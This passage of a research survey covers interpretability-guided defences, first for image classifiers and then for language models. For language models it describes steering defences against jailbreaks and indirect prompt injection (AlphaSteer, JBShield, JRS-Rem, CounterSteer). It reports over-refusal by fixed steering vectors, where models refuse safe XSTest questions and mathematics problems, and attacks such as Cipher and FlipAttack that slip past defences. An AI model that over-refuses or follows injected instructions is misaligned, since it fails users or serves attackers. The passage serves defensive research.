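Another experiment would test whether the neurons themselves matter. It would replace the masked pass with an ordinary one and add a fixed bonus to the logit of the class that the noisy first pass chose. Like a ranked mask, this would favour the first guess, but without using any information about neurons. If it showed the same gain under the nine attacks, the interpretability signal would not be the cause. Separate accuracy figures for the noise-only model under each attack would also help. If that model does as well as IG-Defense under the six transfer attacks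 and fails only under the direct ones, the masks are probably just blocking direct attacks.

Each test should use several noise seeds and report how many images the defence rescues and how many it harms. None requires training a network, and Kulkarni and Weng have published their code. The attacks would also need checking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), a re-evaluation of another defence, warns that adaptive attacks can have bugs.

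## Adversarial training compared with masking at inference

Even if IG-Defense's gains hold up against better attacks, they come on top of adversarial training, since all eleven base models were already adversarially trained. Kulkarni and Weng present the method as a response to the computation adversarial training requires, but a defender who uses it as they tested it must first train a model adversarially or download one already trained that way.

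The paper reports no test of IG-Defense on an ordinarily trained network, where it would probably perform poorly. A standard attack fools such a network on nearly every image, and in the ablation without noise, masking didn't raise worst-case accuracy above the base model's. IG-Defense would therefore depend on random noise to correct almost every initial prediction.

### What each approach costs

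Kulkarni and Weng write that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, takes 150 to 200 times as long as standard training. They don't explain where this figure comes from, and it seems high. An attack with $K$ steps needs $K$ forward and backward passes to build each adversarial example, and the weight update needs one more. Each update then takes about $K+1$ times as much computation as usual, or eight times with the seven steps that Mądry and colleagues used. Training would need 149 attack steps per update to reach 150 this way. Many more passes through the training data could also explain the figure.

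Some versions of adversarial training need less compute. RobustBench lists two fast training methods that reached 43.21% and 43.93% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small network, PreActResNet-18, close to the 44.04% of the much larger network of Mądry and colleagues. Several of IG-Defense's base models were trained with methods that take a single attack step, which by the same count should need roughly twice the compute of standard training. One of these models, the NuAT ResNet-18, has 50.58% accuracy under AutoAttack.

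An adversarially trained network runs at the normal speed for its size at inference, while IG-Defense doubles the time per image. Network size also affects inference time, and the most robust networks are very large. The two numbers in names like WideResNet-34-10 give the network's depth and width, and computation grows roughly with the depth times the square of the width. The best CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard, a WideResNet-94-16, therefore needs seven or eight times as much computation per image as the largest CIFAR-10 network that Kulkarni and Weng tested.

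Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, though by less than it used to. The Mądry network classifies 87.14% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and the current best robust model 93.68%, compared with 94.78% for the ordinary network that RobustBench lists for reference. This comparison favors the robust model, which is larger and was trained on far more images. Bunzel warns that comparisons across different architectures don't isolate the effect of adversarial training. IG-Defense lowers clean accuracy further, by a few tenths of a point on CIFAR-10 but by more than a point on ImageNet with the CLIP-Dissect ranking.

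Adversarial training also needs a full labelled training set, and the best results use millions of extra images, whereas IG-Defense needs only enough images to rank the neurons.

A defender can switch IG-Defense off by skipping the second pass, or adjust it by changing the noise or the number of neurons it keeps. Switching it off halves the computation and restores the base model, but it doesn't recover the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. Adversarial training builds its perturbation budget into the weights, so changing the budget means retraining or keeping several networks.

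Another training-free method, MixedNUTS, does more to improve clean accuracy by combining an ordinary classifier with a robust one. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, it has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for a single WideResNet-70-16 trained on 50 million synthetic images. MixedNUTS gains almost eight points of clean accuracy and loses less than one point of robust accuracy, but it requires running two networks.

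### Better training, more data and larger models

In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had 73.71% robust accuracy. It was trained with 300 million synthetic images, compared with the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10's own training set. Bunzel counted 98 CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard in July 2026, none more recent than 2024, so it may be missing newer results.

The table compares IG-Defense's gain on one network with other improvements on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the change in computation per image, estimated from the size of the networks.

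| Change | Before | After | Gain in points | Computation per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better training methods, 2018 to 2022 (WideResNet-34-10) | 44.04% | 58.04% | 14.0 | Same |
| Extra training images (WideResNet-70-16) | 57.14% | 65.87% | 8.7 | Same |
| Larger network, 1 million synthetic images (WideResNet-28-10 to 70-16) | 60.73% | 64.20% | 3.5 | About 7× |
| Larger network, 300 million synthetic images (WideResNet-82-8 to 94-16) | 71.59% | 73.71% | 2.1 | About 5× |
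| IG-Defense with LO-IR (DAJAT WideResNet-34-10) | 57.72% | 59.41% | 1.7 | 2× |

Better training and more data have brought far larger gains than masking, without slowing the finished network. Masking compares better with enlarging the network. Its 1.7-point gain, if real, requires one doubling of computation, whereas the larger networks in the table gained only about 1.0 to 1.2 points per doubling and also had to be trained.

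Small networks also benefit from more training data. IG-Defense raised the DAJAT ResNet-18 from 52.45% to 53.36% at best. A PreActResNet-18, which is about the same size, reaches 56.66% with 1 million synthetic images and 58.50% with 100 million, though the training methods differ.

The gap is wider on ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack for a billion-parameter model trained on a billion images. To reduce computation, its training starts with a lightweight stage and ends with an intensive one. IG-Defense's best ImageNet result was 35.48%, up from 34.62%. The gap reflects the base models more than masking, because Kulkarni and Weng used much smaller networks. Nobody seems to have added IG-Defense to one of the strongest models, where it may have fewer errors to correct.

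### MeanSparse and the missing gradient

MeanSparse also edits the activations of an adversarially trained network, but it uses no interpretability signal. It doesn't ask what a neuron responds to or which class it supports. For each channel, it takes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the activations on training images, and replaces any activation $a$ close to the mean with the mean itself:

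$$a' = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a-\mu| \le \alpha\sigma \\ a & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The parameter $\alpha$ sets the width of the flattened band. The method assumes that small variations around the mean matter little for ordinary images but give an attacker many small changes to exploit. Clean accuracy falls by less than 0.1 points on all three base models in the table below.

Inside the band, MeanSparse outputs $\mu$ regardless of the input, so the gradient is zero and gives an ordinary gradient-based attack no direction for pushing the activation out. BPDA avoids this problem by using a smooth substitute for the gradient. RobustBench reports results for MeanSparse under both standard AutoAttack and APGD with BPDA.

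| Base model | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, APGD and BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

All three gains became losses. Bunzel gives 75.28% as the best CIFAR-10 result, but that figure is for MeanSparse under AutoAttack, and on current evidence the same network is better without MeanSparse. Croce and colleagues invite outside researchers to submit adaptive evaluations to RobustBench so that defences don't become tuned to AutoAttack.

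MeanSparse's apparent gains of 1.0 to 2.1 points are about the size of IG-Defense's worst-case gains on CIFAR-10. Editing activations can evidently produce gains of this size just by disrupting gradients. IG-Defense has passed a harder test, because its evaluation included transfer attacks, but those attacks did not account for its noise.

### I-Guard: choosing which weights to retrain

Interpretability signals can also guide training. *I-GUARD* (Mamta and Cocarascu, 2025) uses one to decide which weights of a text classifier to retrain. The paper's attacks misspell words phonetically or replace letters with similar-looking characters (LEET). The attacker alters the most important words first and continues until the classifier makes a mistake or no words are left.

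I-Guard starts with 200 texts that the model classifies correctly in their original form and wrongly once altered. It estimates how much each weight $w_j$ matters by

$$I_j = \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}\right| |w_j| ,$$

which approximates how far the loss would change if the weight were zero. The method repeats this ten times for each text, each time with a random quarter of the weights switched off. Mamta and Cocarascu describe the result as an approximate Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages a player's contribution over all possible teams.

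The method then subtracts each weight's score on the original texts from its score on the altered ones. A large difference means the weight matters more when the model is being fooled. I-Guard trains only the parts of the network that contain the top few hundred such weights, using a mixture of original and altered texts.

The table gives the accuracy of BERT, a language model from 2018, first on the original texts and then on the altered ones. The two tasks are checking claims about climate change and classifying the sentiment of posts that mix Hindi and English.

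| Task and alteration | No defence | Adversarial training | I-Guard | Weights retrained by I-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims, phonetic | 71.6%, 51.2% | 71.4%, 75.2% | 69.3%, 69.8% | 21.8% |
| Claims, LEET | 71.6%, 49.9% | 71.6%, 76.9% | 72.1%, 74.8% | 26.1% |
| Sentiment, phonetic | 67.3%, 40.5% | 67.1%, 60.4% | 68.0%, 56.3% | 29.0% |
| Sentiment, LEET | 67.3%, 40.3% | 65.7%, 72.2% | 67.8%, 67.1% | 27.7% |

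Full adversarial training did better than I-Guard on altered text in all four tests, by about two to five points, but I-Guard did better on original text in three of them. I-Guard also helped against alterations it hadn't trained on. With random letters deleted, for example, it raised accuracy on the climate claims from 49.8% to 68.1%.

Several models in the table scored higher on altered text than on the original, a warning sign that also appeared in ATAC's results. The altered test texts probably came from attacks on the undefended model. The figures show that both methods can handle familiar misspellings, but they don't measure how well either method would resist an attacker searching for new ones.

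Mamta and Cocarascu tested the interpretability signal on the sentiment task with LEET by running a control that retrained a random 30% of the weights on the same mixture of texts. Accuracy on altered text rose from 40.3% to 63.0%, compared with 67.1% for I-Guard, so random selection achieved about 85% of I-Guard's improvement. The remaining four points amount to 32 of the 776 test posts. I-Guard unfreezes whole blocks of the network while the control picks scattered weights, so retraining randomly chosen blocks would be a fairer comparison.

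For phonetic changes to the climate claims, retraining 0.016% of BERT's weights (about 18,000) gave 68.5% accuracy on the altered text, almost as high as retraining 21.8% of them. This result didn't hold for the sentiment task with LEET, where retraining a similarly small share gave 47.4% accuracy.

The same method beat adversarial training on Llama-3.2-1B, a larger language model, while retraining only 20 to 25 of 224 small add-on modules. But on tasks with three possible answers, its accuracy on altered text was only 39% to 40%.

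### Attribution-aware refinement

*Explainability-Guided Defense* (Wang, Nayyem and colleagues, 2026) uses attribution to choose which parts of an image a classifier should learn to ignore. The attributions come from LIME, which hides random parts of an image, records how the network's output changes, and fits a linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients serve as the attributions.

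The method flags a feature as spurious if it has a high attribution or a steep gradient that a reference network, a well-trained ResNet-50, doesn't share. It also flags features whose attributions vary a lot when the image changes slightly. It then masks the flagged features and retrains the network with the loss

$$L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda L_{\text{reg}} .$$

Here $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss on FGSM examples, and $L_{\text{reg}}$ penalises steep gradients at the flagged features. After each round of training, the method recomputes the attributions and repeats the process.

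On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 refined this way had 71.41% accuracy under PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.01, about a third of the usual limit, compared with 44.06% for the baseline. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 41.96% and 23.06%. The refined network also trained on adversarial examples, so some improvement would be expected even without LIME. The paper doesn't report results for adversarial training alone or for random masks, so readers can't tell from it how much the attributions contributed.

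There are also signs that the attacks were too weak. In a test on corrupted images, as the limit rose from 0.01 to 0.03, the refined network's accuracy on foggy pictures stayed between 57% and 58% under FGSM but fell from 34.31% to 2.01% under PGD. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on one-step attacks often resist those attacks but few others. Fog was the worst of the twelve corruptions listed, and accuracy under PGD at 0.03 was above 50% for the other eleven.

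Some of those higher figures are hard to believe. With Gaussian noise added to the images, the refined network scored 90.32% under PGD at 0.01, almost 19 points more than on images without noise. At 0.03 it scored 71.44%, close to the RobustBench record, which took a far larger network and 300 million synthetic images. The tests with and without noise may have used different networks or settings. The paper uses only FGSM and PGD, so AutoAttack would be the obvious next check.

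The paper also derives a minimum size for a successful perturbation. The derivation omits the flagged features from the gradient because training has made their gradients small. But an attacker can still change those pixels, and small effects from thousands of them add up.

*Explainability-Driven Defense* (Wang, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method that builds the masks from Grad-CAM maps. It compares hard-edged masks, blurred masks, and masks that remove unstable features found only in the baseline model. Blurred masks helped most against PGD. This evaluation, too, relied on FGSM and PGD.

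### Why adversarial training makes saliency maps sparser

Adversarial training can change a network's attribution maps. An ordinary network's gradient map is usually noisy, with moderate values scattered over the whole image. After adversarial training, most values are close to zero and the rest tend to follow the outlines of objects, although the training objective has no saliency term.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, trace this to the shape of the perturbation budget. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the attacker can move every pixel value by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. For small $\epsilon$, this gives

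$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \epsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right| .$$

Adversarial training therefore acts roughly like ordinary training with a penalty on the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradients, which is the sum of their absolute values. Such penalties tend to push many of the penalized values to exactly zero.

A classifier with two inputs shows why. Suppose its weights must satisfy $2w_1 + w_2 = 2$ to separate the classes, so the first input is twice as informative as the second. Using only the first input, with weights (1, 0), gives an $\ell_1$ norm of 1 and an $\ell_2$ norm of 1. Using both, with weights (0.8, 0.4), raises the $\ell_1$ norm to 1.2 but lowers the $\ell_2$ norm to 0.89. Training against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker therefore encourages the network to ignore weakly informative inputs, while training against an $\ell_2$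 attacker encourages it to give them small weights.

Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer and two classes. As the data and the network grow, and the perturbation budget and the penalty on large weights shrink together at suitable rates, the trained networks approach a classifier $f$ with the lowest possible ordinary loss. Many classifiers may share that lowest loss. Among them, training selects one that minimises

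$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1 \, d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal{B}} ,$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of the data, $[f]_{\mathcal{B}}$ measures how large the weights must be to represent $f$, and $\alpha$ is the limiting ratio of the weight penalty to the budget. Adversarial training in effect breaks the tie in favour of small, sparse gradients.

The proof covers a close variant of adversarial training that matches the original only for certain loss functions, and it doesn't extend to deep networks. Lunk and colleagues studied deep networks experimentally, training ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with different budgets and five random seeds, and examining existing ResNet-50s for ImageNet. On both datasets, models trained with larger budgets had smaller and sparser gradients. Even a budget small enough to leave clean accuracy almost unchanged made the gradients sparser. Neither training against $\ell_2$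 attacks nor a stronger penalty on large weights increased sparsity on the measure they used.

Wang, Nayyem and colleagues argue that interpretability and robustness reinforce each other. The $\ell_2$ result counts against this as a general rule, because training against $\ell_2$ attacks also makes networks robust but does not make their maps sparser. A cleaner gradient map after refinement would not show that LIME had helped, since the FGSM examples used in training could produce one on their own.

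Sparser maps could also cause more false alarms in saliency-based detectors such as the one by Jha and colleagues. If an adversarially trained network relies on fewer pixels even for clean images, blackening the highest-scoring pixels may change its prediction more often.

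## 2025 and 2026: steering language models along interpretable directions

Researchers have applied the same idea to language models, where the attacker usually writes text and no perturbation limit applies. They measure how often an attack gets a harmful reply (the attack success rate) or how often the model refuses (the defence success rate). They measure the attacker's effort in optimisation steps or queries.

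Indirect prompt injection is another threat to language models that use tools. An attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or document that a model may read while doing a task for someone else.

Most of the defences below add or subtract a direction in the model's activations. Some later ones steer individual features from a sparse autoencoder.

### The refusal direction

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens, and each layer produces a list of activations for every token. The model uses the activations for the last token of a prompt to begin its reply, so researchers usually look there for signs of refusal.

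Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, compute the refusal direction from 720 harmful prompts. They sort the prompts by whether the model refused or complied, trim the refused group to the size of the other, and subtract one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{h \in D_r} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{h \in D_c} h .$$

Here $D_r$ contains the last-token activations for prompts the model refused, and $D_c$ contains those for prompts it answered. All the prompts are harmful, so the difference between the two sets should reflect the model's decision more than the topic. *Steering Beyond the Support* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead subtracts the average for harmless prompts from the average for refused harmful ones, which mixes refusal with subject matter.

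As with any steering vector, the defender adds $r$ to the activations at one or more layers. If $g$ is the rest of the network after such a layer, the model computes

$$g(h + \lambda r) \quad \text{instead of} \quad g(h) ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength.

The trouble is that $\lambda r$ doesn't depend on the prompt. An activation's position along the refusal direction changes from $h \cdot r/\|r\|$ to

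$$\frac{h \cdot r}{\|r\|} + \lambda \|r\| ,$$

so every prompt moves the same distance towards refusal. Suppose, as a simplification, that the model refuses whenever this position reaches 5. A plain harmful request is at 6, a jailbreak at 2, an ordinary question at 1, and a harmless question with alarming words in it at 3. Adding 3 stops the jailbreak, but it also moves the harmless question with alarming words to 6. A jailbreak that reaches position 1 looks the same as the ordinary question, and no value of $\lambda$ can separate them.

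In experiments by Sheng and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, always adding the vector made the model refuse every prompt in seven sets of jailbreaks. But the model also answered only 4.0% of the questions in XSTest, down from 92.4% without the vector. XSTest is a set of 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

A defender can try to limit steering to prompts that look harmful. CAST, one such method, compares the model's activations with a reference direction and adds the refusal vector when the similarity falls on the harmful side of a threshold. When Sheng and colleagues ran CAST on three models, all three scored 0% on two sets of mathematics problems. On Llama, most of the problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold.

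### AlphaSteer: steering that vanishes on harmless prompts

AlphaSteer replaces the fixed vector with a matrix $\Delta$ that computes a different steering vector for each prompt:

$$h' = h + \lambda \Delta h .$$

The aim is for $\Delta h$ to be zero on harmless prompts and equal to $r$ on harmful ones. Let the columns of $H_b$ be activations for harmless prompts and those of $H_m$ activations for harmful prompts, and let $R$ contain a copy of $r$ for each harmful prompt. The two requirements are

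$$\Delta H_b = 0 , \qquad \Delta H_m \approx R .$$

Sheng and colleagues meet the harmless-prompt requirement first. For any unit vector $u$, $u^\top H_b H_b^\top u$ is the sum of the squared components of the harmless activations along $u$. If it is zero, no harmless activation has a component along $u$, and $u$ lies in the null space of $H_b H_b^\top$. A standard matrix decomposition gives an orthonormal basis for this null space, which forms the columns of a matrix $\hat U$. The projection $P = \hat U \hat U^\top$ then removes every component outside the null space. If $\Delta = \tilde\Delta P$, then $\Delta H_b = \tilde\Delta P H_b = 0$ for any choice of $\tilde\Delta$.

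That leaves $\tilde\Delta$ free for the harmful prompts. AlphaSteer chooses it by a form of linear regression:

$$\min_{\tilde\Delta} \; \|\tilde\Delta P H_m - R\|^2 + \alpha \|\tilde\Delta P\|^2 .$$

The second term penalizes large entries to avoid overfitting the training prompts. The problem has an exact solution, so the method needs no gradient-based training.

A two-dimensional example shows what the matrix learns. Suppose harmless activations vary only along the first axis, as in (5, 0) and (2, 0), and the one training jailbreak is at (3, 2). The projection keeps only the second coordinate $h_2$. Ignoring the penalty, the regression gives

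$$\Delta h = \frac{h_2}{2}\, r .$$

Harmless prompts get no steering, and the training jailbreak gets exactly $r$. A new jailbreak at (3, 1) gets half of $r$, and one at (3, 0.2) gets a tenth. The protection therefore depends on how far a new jailbreak lies from the directions that harmless prompts occupy.

In practice, the steering on harmless prompts is small but not zero. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per token in each layer, and Sheng and colleagues used about 14,000 harmless prompts, so there is probably no direction in which all of the prompts have zero activation. The researchers treat the 60% of directions with the least activation on harmless prompts as if they were the null space.

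The table compares AlphaSteer with the fixed vector. The refusal rates are the paper's averages over seven attacks, and the last column gives results on 100 school mathematics problems.

| Model | Steering | Jailbreaks refused | XSTest questions answered | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 48.0% | 92.4% | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed vector | 100.0% | 4.0% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 91.2% | 84% |
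| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 20.6% | 97.2% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed vector | 100.0% | 71.6% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlphaSteer | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9b | None | 24.7% | 82.0% | 79% |
| Gemma-2-9b | Fixed vector | 99.4% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9b | AlphaSteer | 98.2% | 79.2% | 79% |

AlphaSteer keeps most of the fixed vector's protection with little harm to ordinary use. It also compares well with fine-tuning. When Sheng and colleagues used the same data to fine-tune Llama to refuse, the model refused 68.6% of the jailbreaks and became worse at following ordinary instructions. Fine-tuning took 20 minutes, compared with 90 seconds for AlphaSteer.

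AlphaSteer did worse on some attacks than its averages suggest. On Llama, it refused only 63% of prompts from the Cipher attack. Against one variant of FlipAttack, it refused 2% of prompts at a steering strength ($\lambda$) of 0.4, 49% at 0.45 and 99% at 0.5, the strength used in the main tests. A jailbreak with only a small component outside the harmless directions would produce this pattern, because the steering it triggers would be weak and need a larger $\lambda$ to have an effect.

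Chen and colleagues found that AlphaSteer's protection depends on the variety of jailbreaks in its training data. They trained it for another model, Mistral-7B, on one to six families of jailbreaks and scored how harmful the replies were. After training on one family, the harmfulness score was 8.8% on that family and averaged 32.3% on the other five. After training on three families, it still averaged 29.6% on the other three. Every score fell below 9% only after training on all six.

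Sheng and colleagues report much better results on unseen attacks, but half of their 2,000 harmful training prompts came from a broad collection of jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, which searches for simulated jailbreak activations that the current steering handles badly, then trains the steering to correct them. This method has the same two-part structure as adversarial training, except that the adversary changes activations instead of inputs and the model's weights stay fixed.

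### JBShield: a toxic concept and a jailbreak concept

In *JBShield*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) concluded that a jailbroken model usually still detects that a request is harmful, but that the jailbreak adds a second signal that favours compliance. They call the two signals the toxic concept and the jailbreak concept, and represent each as a direction.

For the toxic concept, they pair harmful prompts with harmless ones at random and subtract the last-token activations within each pair. If $d_i$ is the difference for pair $i$, the concept is the unit vector $v$ that maximises

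$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} (d_i \cdot v)^2 = N\Big[ (\bar d \cdot v)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(d_i \cdot v) \Big] ,$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference. This is the leading singular vector of the matrix of differences. When the pairs mostly differ in the same way, the first term dominates and $v$ points nearly along the difference of means. When they don't, $v$ may instead follow whatever varies most among the prompts. For the jailbreak concept, the pairs consist of jailbreaks and plain harmful prompts.

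Zhang and colleagues interpreted the directions by comparing them with the vectors the model uses to choose output words. Words such as "toxic" and "danger" matched the harmful direction, while "sure" and "yes" matched the jailbreak direction. This comparison helps check what a direction represents, but it only shows which words the direction would favour if it reached the output unchanged.

JBShield compares each incoming prompt's activations with reference activations for harmless and for harmful prompts, then measures how similar the two resulting differences are to the stored toxic and jailbreak directions. It treats the prompt as a jailbreak only if both similarities exceed their thresholds. A plain harmful request should match only the toxic direction, and the model's own training should handle it. When JBShield detects a jailbreak, it strengthens the toxic concept in the activations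 and weakens the jailbreak concept, so that the model writes its own refusal instead of returning a fixed message.

JBShield needs 30 jailbreak prompts for calibration. Across five models and nine attacks, its detector averaged 95% accuracy, and the full defence lowered the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%. Like the CLIP defences that correct an image only when a measurement looks suspicious, it does nothing about prompts that its detector misses. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) re-evaluated the defence against attackers who took it into account and found that the 0% attack success originally reported in some settings did not hold.

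### Removing what an image adds

Vision-language models often answer harmful requests that they would refuse without a picture. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) report that even a blank image raised the success rate of harmful requests to LLaVA-1.5-7B by 28.13%. They studied requests whose text was openly harmful, so that the model could not simply have overlooked the harm. Many of the harmful replies contained warnings that the activity was illegal or dangerous. Simple classifiers could almost perfectly separate harmless prompts, refused prompts and successful jailbreaks in the model's middle and later layers.

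Their defence, JRS-Rem, uses a jailbreak direction computed from 50 jailbroken and 50 refused examples:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{jail}} - \mu_{\text{ref}}}{\|\mu_{\text{jail}} - \mu_{\text{ref}}\|} .$$

This is built like AlphaSteer's refusal direction with the sign reversed. JRS-Rem, however, subtracts only the part of it that the image contributed. It runs the prompt with and without the image and measures how far the image moved the activations along $d$:

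$$s = \big(h(\text{image, text}) - h(\text{text})\big) \cdot d .$$

If this movement makes up a large enough part of the image's total effect (a cosine similarity above 0.2), JRS-Rem subtracts it from the last-token activations at the start of the reply, so that $\hat h = h(\text{image, text}) - s\,d$. Because $d$ has length 1, the corrected activations satisfy

$$\hat h \cdot d = h(\text{image, text}) \cdot d - s = h(\text{text}) \cdot d .$$

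The correction therefore returns the model's position along this direction to what it would have been with the text alone. It leaves the image's other effects in place, whereas the token masking described earlier deletes parts of the image. Wei and colleagues don't offer JRS-Rem as a defence against text-only jailbreaks, because restoring the text-only position doesn't help if the text alone would have produced a harmful reply.

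The table shows attack success rates before and after adding JRS-Rem for three collections of harmful requests, each paired with a related picture.

| Model | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | RedTeam2K |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.9%, 12.4% | 81.4%, 11.7% | 49.8%, 21.9% |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 71.7%, 2.1% | 73.1%, 5.1% | 39.2%, 9.1% |
| InternVL-Chat-19B | 31.7%, 6.1% | 73.1%, 5.7% | 43.6%, 9.6% |
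| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.4%, 0.9% | 6.0%, 2.9% | 7.0%, 3.1% |

The largest gains were on older models. Qwen3-VL-8B already refused nearly all of these requests. It was the only one of the six models tested to lose accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, where it fell from 86.8% to 85.3%. JRS-Rem was weaker when the harmful content was only in the picture. On that version of HADES, the success rate of attacks on LLaVA fell from 67.0% to 35.3%.

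Wei and colleagues also ran a control that many papers on interpretability-guided defences omit. They removed an equally large component along a random direction, which left LLaVA's attack success rate on HADES at 84.2%. They then added the jailbreak direction on requests the model had refused. The model complied with 67.7% to 80.1% of them, depending on the strength, compared with at most 1.6% for a random direction. This is good evidence that the direction affects refusal and isn't just correlated with it.

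### CounterSteer: steering retrieved text

Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, applies steering to prompt injection. The direction $d$ again comes from a difference of averages, this time between cases in which the model followed an embedded instruction and cases in which it resisted. CounterSteer subtracts the direction from every token of text that a tool returns, as the model reads it:

$$h' = \|h\| \, \frac{h - \alpha\sigma d}{\|h - \alpha\sigma d\|} .$$

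Here $\sigma$ is the typical spread of activations along $d$, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Rescaling the result to the activation's original length means that steering changes only its direction.

Like the fixed refusal vector, CounterSteer is always on, but it acts only on retrieved text. It doesn't alter the user's request, and it leaves conversations without tool results unchanged. It also has no detector for an attacker to evade. In a pilot, Russinovich found that the fixed vector did better than AlphaSteer.

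CounterSteer uses a direction only if a causal test shows that subtracting it makes the model follow fewer injected instructions and adding it makes the model follow more. (One of the five models already followed every injection in this test, so only subtraction could be checked for that model.) A direction that detects attacks well may not help stop them. One rejected direction separated attacks cleanly from other text, but steering along it lowered the attack success rate only from 30.3% to 29.9%.

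AgentDojo is a benchmark in which models use tools to complete tasks while reading injected text. The table shows how often attackers achieved their aim in 180 cases. It also shows how many harmless tasks each model still completed with CounterSteer, out of those it could normally complete.

| Model | Compromised, no defence | Compromised, CounterSteer | Harmless tasks kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
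| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100.0% |

With CounterSteer, gpt-oss-20b was compromised only in tasks where the user had told it to act on instructions in the retrieved text. None of the other 141 cases ended in a compromise, compared with 39% without a defence.

Steering reduces performance more when the model has to reason closely about the steered text. When Russinovich placed test questions inside that text, gpt-oss-20b lost 10.8 points on multiple-choice questions and 15.2 on following detailed instructions, though its score on school mathematics didn't change. Random directions of the same size reduced performance on harmless tasks even more, so much of the loss seems to come from disturbing the activations in any direction. Attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time with the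 chosen direction and 19.1% with a random one, but Russinovich tried too few random directions for a statistically significant result.

### What the defence-aware tests covered

AlphaSteer, JRS-Rem and CounterSteer were each tested at least once against an attacker with full access to the defended model. Russinovich also tested attackers who could only send inputs and see the results. The table gives the attack success rates.

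| Defence and model | Access | Budget | Cases | No defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaSteer, Llama-3.1-8B | Full | 200 steps | Not stated | 42.5% | 4.5% |
| JRS-Rem, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Full | 3,000 steps | 100 | 79% | 6% to 14% |
| CounterSteer, gpt-oss-20b, calling the attacker's tool | Full | Up to 500 steps | 52 | 42% | 4% |
| CounterSteer, gpt-oss-20b, changing a legitimate call | Full | Up to 500 steps | 52 | 54% | 2% |
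| CounterSteer, gpt-oss-20b, changing a legitimate call | Queries | 24 wordings per case | 18 | 100% | 72% |
| CounterSteer, gpt-oss-20b, AutoDojo attacks | Queries | 6 rounds | 36 attack settings | 67.3% | 17.5% |

Against the attack with full access, AlphaSteer had a defence success rate of 95.5%, compared with 79.5% for the fixed vector and 57.5% for the undefended model. The attack was not very strong, since it failed on more than half of the prompts even without a defence, and several of the ready-made attacks in the paper's main tests did better on the undefended model. Cipher, which was not aimed at AlphaSteer, succeeded on 37% of its prompts despite the defence. That is about eight times the 4.5% success rate of the attack with full access, so 4.5% is a poor estimate of the worst case.

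Sheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaSteer creates a more complex geometry that slows the attack's progress. If so, the attack might succeed more often with more than 200 steps; Russinovich allowed 500.

JRS-Rem's defence-aware test was longer but has a similar problem. The three versions of the attack succeeded in 14%, 6% and 12% of cases, and an attack computed without knowledge of the defence succeeded in 12%. The ordinary HADES pictures, which were not optimised, had succeeded in 12.4% of cases against JRS-Rem and 84.9% against the undefended model. The optimised attack succeeded in only 79% of cases against the undefended model. The samples differ, but the optimisation seems to have added little or nothing, even without a defence in place.

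The attack also had to use the same alteration for all 100 examples, which is harder than tailoring one to each. A real attacker could try all four attacks on every example. Wei and colleagues don't report how much the successes overlap, so the combined success rate could be from 14% to 44%.

Russinovich examined this problem. In the test on calls to the attacker's tool, attacks optimised with knowledge of the exact steering direction and strength succeeded in 2 of 52 cases (95% interval 1.1% to 13.0%). On the undefended model, the optimised attacks succeeded in 22 cases and plain injections in 26, so the optimised text was no stronger than ordinary text. Russinovich therefore says these figures are not evidence of a strong attack.

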